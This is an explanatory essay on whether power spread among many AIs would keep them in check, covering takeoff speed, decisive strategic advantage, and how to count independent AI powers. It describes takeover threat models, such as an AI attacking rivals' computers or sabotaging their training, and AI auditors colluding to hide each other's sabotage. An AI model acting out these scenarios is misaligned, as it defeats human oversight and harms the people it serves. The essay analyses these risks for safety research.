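# Power spread among many AIs, and whether law, police, markets and customs can restrain them

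## The idea of many AIs checking one another

In discussions of AI safety, a *multipolar world* is a future in which multiple actors hold comparable power and none can overrule all the others. The actors may be states, companies or AI systems. Some researchers and company founders expect such a world to be safer than one with a single dominant AI. Their reasoning, long familiar from politics, is that if one system turned out to have dangerous goals, or served someone who did, the others would have the strength and a motive to stop it. Critics reply that the AIs might join forces, or that they might restrain each other well enough but still leave people with little.

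The idea developed in response to a different scenario, in which one AI outgrows everything else. A company builds a system that is good at AI research. The system helps build a better successor, which does the same more quickly, and before long the company, or the system itself, is so far ahead that competitors who were a few months behind can no longer interfere. *Takeoff* is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. A hard takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a soft one lasts years. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes an extreme hard takeoff, in which a toy system about as clever as a cow on 1 January is building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

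The leader in such a race might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of the world. The term is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) cautioned that all the copies of an AI program might together outproduce the rest of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, because the copies might work for different people with different aims.

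It matters what counts as a separate AI. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, with some independence from the person who started it. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A million instances could therefore act as a million rivals or more like a single actor. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo supposed that one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs. Counting copies of the same AI as one mind, he concluded that about ten minds would then decide almost everything.

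If a leader used its advantage and no rival could resist it afterwards, the result would be a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and effectively control such things as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a friendly machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left everyone alone, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. A singleton can therefore contain many independent agents, as a liberal state does, provided that none is powerful enough to refuse its orders.

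Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races and steer evolution away from grim outcomes, but a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation. A badly run state among many others instead falls behind, loses people to emigration, or faces citizens who demand what their neighbours have. The case for many AIs starts from these ordinary corrections. Bostrom nonetheless thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

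### How the idea developed

The earliest date given for the idea is about 1990, and it rests on Eric Drexler's memory. In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him around then to publish it. The idea was that engineers could get trustworthy answers from AIs they did not trust by having several diverse systems check one another and making sure the systems did not cooperate. Drexler (2019) developed the argument in more detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*. The arrangement he describes resembles an office more than a society. AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose among the plans with the help of competing AI critics, specialised agents carry out the steps, and other systems monitor the budget and compliance with the rules. People decide which components exist and which of them can exchange information.

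In other versions, the AIs that check one another are out in the world and less carefully arranged. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described one such version in a talk at Stanford in October 2007, which a reader transcribed in the comments under Grace's summary. Omohundro expected AIs to think too fast for people to monitor, "but AIs could monitor AIs". Humans and a large population of AIs would live under a common constitution, and each member would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. Omohundro left the question of how to create that interest largely to future work by economists, psychologists and others. By 2009 there was an economist's version of the idea, in which people should care less about what robots value than about whether people and robots both keep a law that settles disputes peacefully.

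Bostrom's 2014 book gave multipolar outcomes much less space than a single winner, and it was not optimistic about them. One worry was that owners of digital workers would keep copying them until the last copy, working as hard as it could, earned only enough to cover its running costs. In January 2015, Grace invited researchers to discuss projects on futures with "a large number of similarly influential agents" (*Event: Multipolar AI workshop with Robin Hanson*). Hanson, an economist, was by then the best-known advocate of the view that such futures were more likely than a single winner.

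The argument reached a wider public that December, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the new organisation's aim of AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower". Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) quoted and examined this remark. Altman has kept a similar view. At an event covered in Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (2025), he hoped for "way more good AI that can counteract the bad" and stopped short of endorsing stronger outside regulation.

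OpenAI's plan met objections within days. Alexander imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr Amoral, who does not bother. He argued that Dr Amoral would win any fair race, and that publishing the designs would make the race fair. He granted that a slow takeoff would probably produce many roughly equal AIs, which people could adjust until they cooperated well. But he thought a fast takeoff more plausible, and it would leave no time for a population of AIs to form. Bostrom later made a related point, supposing that a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a long lead can spend the six months and stay ahead. In a close race, a developer who stops to do the work loses the lead to someone less careful. Steps that keep power spread may therefore make each AI less safe, and the benefits of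 having many AIs have to outweigh that risk.

Interest revived in 2025 and 2026, when the single-AI and many-AI views gained the nicknames AI "monotheism" and AI "polytheism". Part of polytheism's appeal is that it allows mistakes. The makers of a singleton have one chance to get its goals right, whereas in a large population the faults of early AIs do limited damage, and builders can learn from them when making later ones. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay connected with the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, lists dangers on both sides. In a multipolar world, many actors might hold the means to launch a catastrophic attack, and some might keep attempting takeovers. But a single project would attract ruthless people to its top positions, and rival powers that saw it about to win might strike first. The essay concludes that people have explored multipolar futures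 too little, but does not show that such futures are safer.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the picture of a single giant mind almost certainly wrong. They point to history, in which language, writing and bureaucracy each raised intelligence by joining minds together. They also cite their own experiment, in which AI models rewarded only for accurate reasoning began to produce internal debates between different points of view. They want AI agents to work inside institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and roles such as courts and markets. A labour department's AI, for instance, might audit a company's hiring algorithm. "Power must check power," they write. Their evidence gives more support to the claim that capable AI will be plural than to the claim that plural AIs will restrain each other. An internal debate that improves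 a model's arithmetic is weak evidence about what two powerful agents would do if both could gain by colluding.

### Four premises

The case for safety in numbers combines several claims that could fail separately:

1. Capability stays spread, so that no AI, and nobody who controls AIs, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The AIs remain rivals and do not act as one.
3. Rivals or institutions stop each AI from seizing power.
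4. The same restraints also protect people.

If each of the four claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all of them are true is about 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how quickly doubts about each claim add up. Disaster would not necessarily follow if the argument failed, because the AIs might have goals that suit people. The argument is attractive because it seems to work even if some AIs have bad goals, provided that enough of the others obstruct them.

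Whether capability stays spread among many AIs depends largely on how fast takeoff is and how soon competitors catch up. In a contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the burden of proof on those who expect a single winner. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than everyone else combined.

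Rivalry is harder to judge from the outside, because many AIs don't necessarily provide many independent checks. Bostrom observed that if the AIs are copies or slight variations of one template, they may all contain the same flaw, and free sharing of code makes such sameness more likely. AIs could also collude, meaning they coordinate against the people or rules they are meant to serve, or merge, replacing themselves with a single AI that pursues an agreed mix of their goals. Bostrom also inferred that if having many AIs does help, it might be better for one developer to build them all and balance their strengths. However, AIs from the same developer are the most likely to share a flaw.

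Even real rivals may fail to stop one another. Much depends on the *offence-defence balance*, the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend. Bostrom's example is an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to guard against. With many independent centres of power, somebody eventually releases it, perhaps by accident, and every additional actor with access makes that more likely. A balance of power deters an actor from seizing control, but it does little to prevent damage that no one intended. Bostrom pointed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when simple trading algorithms interacted in ways their owners had not foreseen and share prices plunged.

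People can lose even if the AIs restrain each other perfectly. Bostrom noted that modern humans competed with one another, and that this did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. In the hopeful version of a multipolar world, AIs compete for human customers and investors as companies do, under a state strong enough to enforce the law. Bostrom's less attractive comparison was seventeenth-century Europe, with AIs as the great powers and human populations as small principalities, each hoping it had picked the winning side. In such a world, a treaty among the AIs may keep the peace for generations without giving people a say in it.

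### Cooperation when the game repeats

Much of the argument depends on whether rivals will keep to a rule that each could gain by breaking. Game theorists study this problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the usual story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by informing. The table shows one player's payoff for each combination of choices, and the letter game theorists use for that payoff.

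| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so defecting is better whatever the other does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

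Now let the same two players meet again and again, with no last round that they can foresee. Write δ, a number between 0 and 1, for the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with the present one. It reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round at all. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects receives T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

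δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Cheating gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round, so it has no advantage once the later rounds together count for at least as much as today. At δ = 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 15 points and cheating 9. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. A harsher threat would not lower the threshold, because a player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting.

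Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If both players defect in every round, neither has a reason to change, however patient they are. The threat of punishment works only if each player can see what the other did. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A successful seizure of power also removes the threat, because nobody is left who can punish it. An AI that could take 5 points in every future round by defecting once would gain by doing so at any value of δ. Repeated play can therefore restrain AIs only while none of them is close to a decisive strategic advantage.

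The calculation also leaves out everyone except the two players. "Cooperating" might mean that two AIs respect each other's property, or that two AI auditors keep quiet about each other's sabotage, and if the payoffs are the same, the threshold is one half in both cases. In the original story, the suspects cooperate by keeping the truth from the police. Drexler therefore counts repeated decisions with observable actions among the conditions that help AIs to collude, and recommends fixed systems that carry no memory from one problem to the next. But traders and neighbours rely on memory and visible conduct to keep each other honest, so a designer who removes both to prevent a conspiracy also removes one way for AIs to enforce contracts with one another.

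## How many independent AI powers there would be

The threat of later punishment restrains an AI only while it cannot win outright now. A leader's chance of winning outright depends on how far behind its rivals are, and on whether it can turn its head start into power they cannot resist before they catch up. If no leader manages this, several AI powers remain. They are hard to count because a thousand agents may run on one set of weights, take orders from one company or make the same mistakes.

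### When a head start becomes decisive

Most accounts of a single winner depend on *self-improvement*, in which each AI helps build a better one. This would produce a single winner only under four conditions. The leader's nearest rival must be well behind. Each improvement must help enough with the next one to keep the process going. Each round must take much less time than the rival needs to catch up, or the leader will complete only one or two before the rival begins its own. The leader must also turn its greater ability into power over others quickly, because its rivals keep improving while it prepares to act.

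A simple formula shows how the gap and the speed of improvement interact. Suppose that a follower retraces the leader's path exactly, L months later, and that capability on this path doubles every D months. At time t the leader has 2^(t/D) times the capability it started with, and the follower has 2^((t − L)/D) times the same amount. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the leader is ahead:

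2^(L/D)

| Capability doubles every | Follower one month behind | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year** | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| **Month** | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| **Week** | 20 | 8,192 | 67 million |

A three-month lag is a small handicap if capability doubles once a year, but if it doubles every week, the follower has only about one eight-thousandth of the leader's capability. These ratios need careful interpretation because capability has no natural unit. An AI that can handle tasks eight times as long as its rival can handle is not necessarily eight times as powerful, and a small advantage in the right skill, such as breaking into computers, could matter a great deal.

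The doubling time need not stay fixed either. It stays fixed if an AI's rate of progress is proportional to its present capability. If returns diminish, so that the rate of progress rises only with the square root of capability, then capability grows with the square of the time elapsed. In that case, a leader one year into the process is ahead of a follower three months behind by a factor of (12/9)², or about 1.8, but after four years the factor is only (48/45)², or about 1.14. The follower catches up in relative terms even though it progresses no faster than the leader did at the same stage.

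Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on. After 21 months the leader has doubled its capability three times and the follower, still three months behind, has doubled twice, so the leader is twice as capable. Less than three months later the leader has doubled six times and the follower not quite three, so the leader is almost 9 times as capable. Growth cannot continue like this, since it would require infinitely many doublings within two years, but the example shows how a lead that looks harmless for most of a takeoff could become very large near the end.

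Some evidence suggests diminishing returns. Language models improve less with each additional unit of computing power, and the field's steady progress has depended on rapidly growing numbers of researchers and chips. Physical limits also slow progress. Training a large new model usually takes months, so a developer with a three-month lead may not finish even one training run before the follower catches up. New chip factories and power stations take longer to build. But a leader could improve some things faster, such as the tools and memory around a model, and future AIs may learn continuously without a new training run. The speed of progress is also hard to observe. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

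Even a large lead in ability has to produce results in time. An AI might break into its rivals' computers within days, where it could delete their models or, less conspicuously, introduce small faults into their training. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would take years. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of this race between attack and defence. The first powerful AI needs some amount of time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower any rival without a defence. The second AI appears after a lag and then needs time to prepare its defence. One AI prevails if

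attack time < lag + defence time.

The length of takeoff does not affect the result, because both AIs have to go through it. The inequality favours the leader, since a defender who can prepare as fast as the attacker still loses by the length of the lag. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take only days, might on this model put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or higher. But if the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes about 30 and a defence about 3, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. The result therefore depends on estimates of these three times, which the model does not supply. The model also assumes that the first AI knows it is first and strikes as soon as it can.

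The speed of progress still matters indirectly. For a given lag, a shorter doubling time makes the leader more capable compared with its target, which probably shortens the time it needs for an attack. In practice, the outcome depends on how the lag itself changes as progress accelerates, and the best-known argument for a single winner in a soft takeoff had problems on this point.

### Whether one project could win a soft takeoff

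Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world, even if the future were like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Christiano had suggested that comparison, and Kokotajlo accepted it for the sake of argument. Most people who expect a soft takeoff expect several AIs of similar strength instead.

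Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. No state ever got 30 years ahead, so the great powers kept one another in check. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a 3-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. At a hundred times the speed, about four months would be enough. Technology projects often have leads of that size.

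Kokotajlo disputed the usual objection that, to pull ahead, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can use all public innovations plus the ones it has kept secret, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even if everyone else together discovers far more. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" eventually, relying on money from investors or governments while they used their best AI themselves. Leaks would shorten the lead, but faster research would not make people and offices leak a hundred times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb.

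A few months later he found a mistake, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 300 secret ideas and its closest rival finds 100 a year, the rival needs three years to catch up. If research becomes ten times as fast, the rival finds 1,000 a year and needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 3,000 secret ideas.

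Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This comparison assumes that every project relies on its own discoveries. If the leader makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and gets the rest from public research, most of its acceleration comes from research that also speeds up its rivals, so its lead in time shrinks. In the formula above, L falls along with D, so the factor 2^(L/D) need not grow sharply when progress speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

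This removes the main support for the original estimate, but a single winner is still possible. Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would be decisive if someone could keep it. He also thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of takeoff would probably get far enough ahead. In the comparison with cars, the leader's own engine would supply about 30 per cent of its acceleration instead of 10, though most would still come from the wind. And a company might not need to defeat a great power if it could gain control of one, for instance by lobbying with the help of advanced AI. Kokotajlo reported that Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, and doubted only that a company could.

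Secrecy also costs a project money. A project needs chips, electricity and data from the rest of the world, and one that refuses to sell its inventions has less money to buy these than competitors who sell theirs. Rich backers can cover the losses for a while, as Google's parent company did for the AI laboratory DeepMind when it was losing roughly a billion dollars a year. How long they would have to do so depends on the length of takeoff. A large company can afford three years of losses, but perhaps not if competitors that sell their inventions grow several times over in the same period.

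In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly, a market that tends to end up with one supplier because a single large one can serve everybody more cheaply than several can. Naam spent thirteen years at Microsoft, whose operating system was hard to leave because so many programs and colleagues depended on it. Language models lack that lock-in, so customers can easily switch between them. Naam therefore thinks that competition among companies with closed models already removes much of the danger of monopoly, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce it further.

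Low switching costs are a good reason to expect several sellers, but they are a weaker answer to Kokotajlo. A company that keeps its best AI for its own research is no longer trying to win customers, so its rivals can take its whole market and still fall behind. The expense of training also weakens Naam's conclusion, since an industry with very high fixed costs may support only a few firms even if customers move freely among them. Competition during a boom is also weak evidence of how many firms will remain afterwards. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns of a crash like those in railway history, after which dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators acted first.

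Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. This is a large concession, because many of his opponents believe it could. The two sides disagree partly about how concentrated the industry will be and partly about how much harm a single competitor could do.

### The leaders in late 2026

In late 2026 several leading AI companies were close together. In the October edition of the newsletter *Patience on AI*, Patience (2026) described Muse Wonder as Meta's first model at the frontier, alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days after releasing it, Meta published the weights of another large model for anyone to use. Patience thinks that open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, even if few customers use them.

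The gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of how fast capability spreads, because anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the main open-weight releases since 2024 and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one's score on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

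These lags have both risen and fallen. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag then grew by another 29 days because no better open model came out. The lag grows daily and drops with each new release, so a single measurement depends a good deal on its date.

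Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. It put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). That is an appreciable advantage, but not enough to take over the world. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long.

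Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The rates may well change, since a follower can copy methods that the leader has already found but has to make its own discoveries once it catches up. The choice of test matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that past models shouldn't all be measured with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is tied to the period in which it was designed. When most models can pass an old test, they look closer in ability than they are.

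All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a company planning to keep its progress secret would be especially unlikely to publish its best results. Some secrecy of the kind Kokotajlo described already exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) evaluated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a mild form of hoarding and a sensible business practice, but it prevents outsiders from checking how large the lead is.

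Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents involved, and how the company divides its computing power among uses. These figures would help show whether a developer was using more of its chips to develop its next model and fewer to answer customers' requests.

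How long a lead in AI lasts depends partly on whether it comes from algorithms or chips. A rival can learn an algorithm from a published paper or a new employee, which ends the original owner's advantage. Chips are harder to share because two companies cannot run different experiments on the same chip at the same time. A small group with the best idea in the field may therefore still depend on whoever owns enough chips to test it.

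Developers might also choose to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that they adopt common capability limits and cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Such limits are meant for safety, but they would also affect how many powers there are. If the leader waited at a limit for longer than its rivals lagged behind, they would all reach that limit before it moved on. Pachocki suggested using *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Two developers' models at the same limit could still differ considerably in what they learned during those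 later stages.

According to public figures, the leading developer is months ahead of its rivals, and a doubling also takes months. At a doubling time of 5.5 months, a developer would need a lead of 16.5 months to be ahead by a factor of eight. A single winner would need a much larger hidden lead, or progress so much faster than today's that rivals could not narrow the gap in time.

### What counts as one AI

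Suppose three companies each have two models and run a million copies of each. There are then six million instances, six models and three developers. The number of owners may be different again, since one investor can hold shares in two of the companies and all three may rent machines from the same data-centre business.

The number of independent AI powers depends on what might go wrong. A million copies of one model offer no protection against a fault in that model. A chief executive who wants to misuse the company's AIs, or a thief who gains the same access, controls all of the company's models at once. Whoever runs a data centre can switch off the machines of competing companies. But two copies of the same model can bargain hard against each other for a buyer and a seller, because their instructions differ. Instances may therefore count as separate in everyday disputes, but for a seizure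 of power it is usually more cautious to count developers. A developer can change the behaviour of a million copies overnight by changing the weights they share, which no government can do to a million citizens.

Counting developers is not enough either if one of them is much bigger than the rest. Economists and political scientists deal with this by calculating an *effective number*. They square each actor's share of the total, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. Ten equal actors have an effective number of ten. For four actors with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, it is

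1 / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.30 = 3.3.

The 0.30 has a simple meaning. If the shares are shares of computing power, it is the chance that two units of computing power, picked at random, belong to the same actor. Now let the two largest actors act as one. The shares become 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the effective number falls to 1 / 0.54, or 1.9. Four company names remain on the list, but the world is closer to having two powers, one of them much stronger than the other. (Why the top two might join forces is a matter for the discussion of collusion and merger.)

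Anyone using the formula has to choose which shares to count. A company might have a fifth of the world's AI customers and half of its most advanced chips, and its share of chips would be the better guide to its chances in a crisis. A small actor with an unusually good means of attack could also win suddenly, even when the effective number is high.

### When many agents form one actor

Calculating shares also requires deciding where one actor ends and the next begins, a question that philosophers who study companies and states have worked on for years. In the interview *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman 2026), Christian List, who helped develop the theory of *group agency*, said that any agent must have some representation of its environment, have goals, and be able to act on the environment in pursuit of those goals. A crowd moving through a public square may form patterns that nobody planned,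 but it has no goals as a crowd. A company, a state or the Roman Catholic Church can meet all three conditions. List regards such bodies as the first artificial agents, and the Church as one of the oldest group agents still in existence.

For AIs, this means that organisation matters most. A million copies of one model that answer separate customers, with no common plan and no way to exchange information, are like the crowd in this respect. If their developer gives them a shared memory, a common task and a way of dividing the work, they become more like a company. Agents from different developers could be organised this way too. Sharing weights makes it easier for AIs to act as one, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. List also pointed out that companies can cause harm for which no individual is clearly responsible. Courts and police would face the same difficulty when deciding which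 AI to punish.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), five researchers at Google DeepMind, suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a network of agents that have different skills and individually lack general ability. They define AGI as a system that can do any task that people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build it as a single system, which the developer can test before release.

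Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides it up. A second searches for company filings and market news, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then puts the results together. None of the four could have written the report alone. A network of millions of agents that can find one another, pass on tasks and buy the skills they lack may become generally capable without any developer having built a general system.

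The researchers expect this mainly because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs. Businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates a market for specialized models and for software that sends each task to the right one. Common standards speed this up by letting agents from different makers communicate. The change could be gradual, or it could be abrupt if somebody introduces a better way to coordinate existing agents. Human specialists might supply some of the missing skills, especially for physical work, without setting the network's objectives.

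A patchwork would be easy to miss because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Another sign would be a cluster of agents that stays together and exchanges unusually large amounts of information, which could mean it is starting to act as a single decision-maker.

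Part of their case is now out of date. When they wrote, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that took a person three hours, while Mozilla's later figures give about twelve hours for one closed model. As single models become more capable, fewer jobs require a network. Their argument about cost still holds, because a cheap specialist can be worth using even when an expensive generalist could do the work.

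A network's general ability does not determine how many powers it contains. The researchers distinguish between agents that form something like a firm and agents that deal with one another in something like a market. A market can produce things that none of its members understands and still have no goals. By List's conditions it is not an agent, however capable, and its members can remain rivals. An automated firm has goals and counts as one actor even if it contains ten thousand models. Patience's newsletter gives a small commercial example in Google's new Gemini agent for office work, which chooses among models by itself. A customer may be using many models, but one company decides how they fit together.

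### Different models, similar answers

AI systems with different owners may still behave alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that language models from different developers give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended questions. Asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models they tested compared it to a river. Some people would also choose a river, but the range of answers was surprisingly narrow for systems from competing companies. A plausible explanation is that developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods.

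Whether this matters depends on what the models are used for. In his interview, List described an experiment by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who took a class's answers to a multiple-choice exam and imagined a student who always gave the most common one. The imaginary student did far better on average than the real ones. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability theory, explains why. If 11 judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Eleven AI auditors that all make the same mistakes would likewise be no more accurate than one, but would cost eleven times as much.

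The effective number can take account of this. Give each pair of AIs a similarity between 0 and 1, where 1 means that they always behave alike. For N equally powerful AIs with the same similarity z between every pair, the effective number becomes

N / (1 + (N − 1)z).

Ten AIs with a similarity z of one half count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent AIs. A million count as just under 2. Once AIs are this similar, adding more barely raises the number, and it would be better to add one built differently. These figures are only illustrations, since no one has measured z for what an AI does when it has a chance to take power. Similar metaphors are poor evidence of similar aims. Two lawyers trained at the same school may draft nearly identical contracts and still represent opposing clients.

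Tomašev and colleagues note that agents copied from one base model may work together with less conflict over aims, which is useful to a developer who wants a reliable team. But their similarity also makes them poor checks on one another.

It also weakens one of the simplest arguments for a world of many AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively consider such a world safer, imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI won out, people would have a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be on their side, and people could try to form alliances with others. This comparison assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others'. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If all ten are built the same way and inherit the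 same values, the chance is still 10 per cent.

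## Balance of power: when rivals restrain each other

Even AIs with very different values could end up under one ruler if nobody stopped the most ambitious of them. The hope is that a *balance of power* would stop it, meaning that each actor holds back from seizing control because it expects the others to be strong enough to defeat it. The actors need not be friendly or law-abiding for this to work.

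### Balance, equality and peace

Writers have long used "balance of power" loosely. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, recall that the political scientist Ernst Haas counted eight meanings in 1953. The term can even mean dominance. In its 2002 security strategy, the United States promised "a balance of power that favors human freedom" when it was far more powerful than any other state. Most American scholars trained during the Cold War use the term to mean rough equality of power between two or more states.

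Rivals can deter each other without being equally strong. In the earlier example, four AI powers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the world's computing power. The largest is stronger than any other, but the other three have 60 per cent together, so it should expect to lose if the others would unite against it in time. Equal strength doesn't guarantee deterrence, either. If two equally strong AIs can each disable the other by attacking first, only doubt about whether the attack would work deters them.

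A balance of power can also survive a great deal of war, or even depend on it. European coalitions fought Napoleon for years to stop France from dominating the continent. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ask separately whether balances last and whether they bring peace.

A balance of power also does not protect the weak. When one great power gains territory, the others can keep their relative positions by taking some too. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in three stages until nothing was left in 1795, and the balance among the three survived. AIs could similarly keep each other in check while dividing up what people own.

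### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

Economists use *anarchy* to mean a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) argues that anarchy is a kind of order, but a fragile one. Its examples include nations competing for resources, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. AIs that no court or police force could control would be in the same position.

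In the model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, which includes defence. If the two sides put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, their success p₁ and p₂ follows the rule

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m.

Success can mean the chance of winning everything or the share of resources each side ends up with. The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of fighting. Extra effort brings little extra success when m is small, but a slightly stronger side wins most of the time when m is large.

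Suppose one side starts with 10 per cent more resources than the other, and both always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. The stronger side then puts in 10 per cent more effort, and its odds of winning a single winner-take-all contest are 1.1^m to 1. If the sides instead divide the resources in proportion to their success and fight again with what they hold, each round raises the ratio of their resources to the power m.

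| Decisiveness m | Stronger side's chance in one winner-take-all contest | Ratio of resources after five rounds of division |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 51% | 1.003 |
| **1** | 52% | 1.1 |
| **2** | 55% | 21 |
| **3** | 57% | 11 billion |

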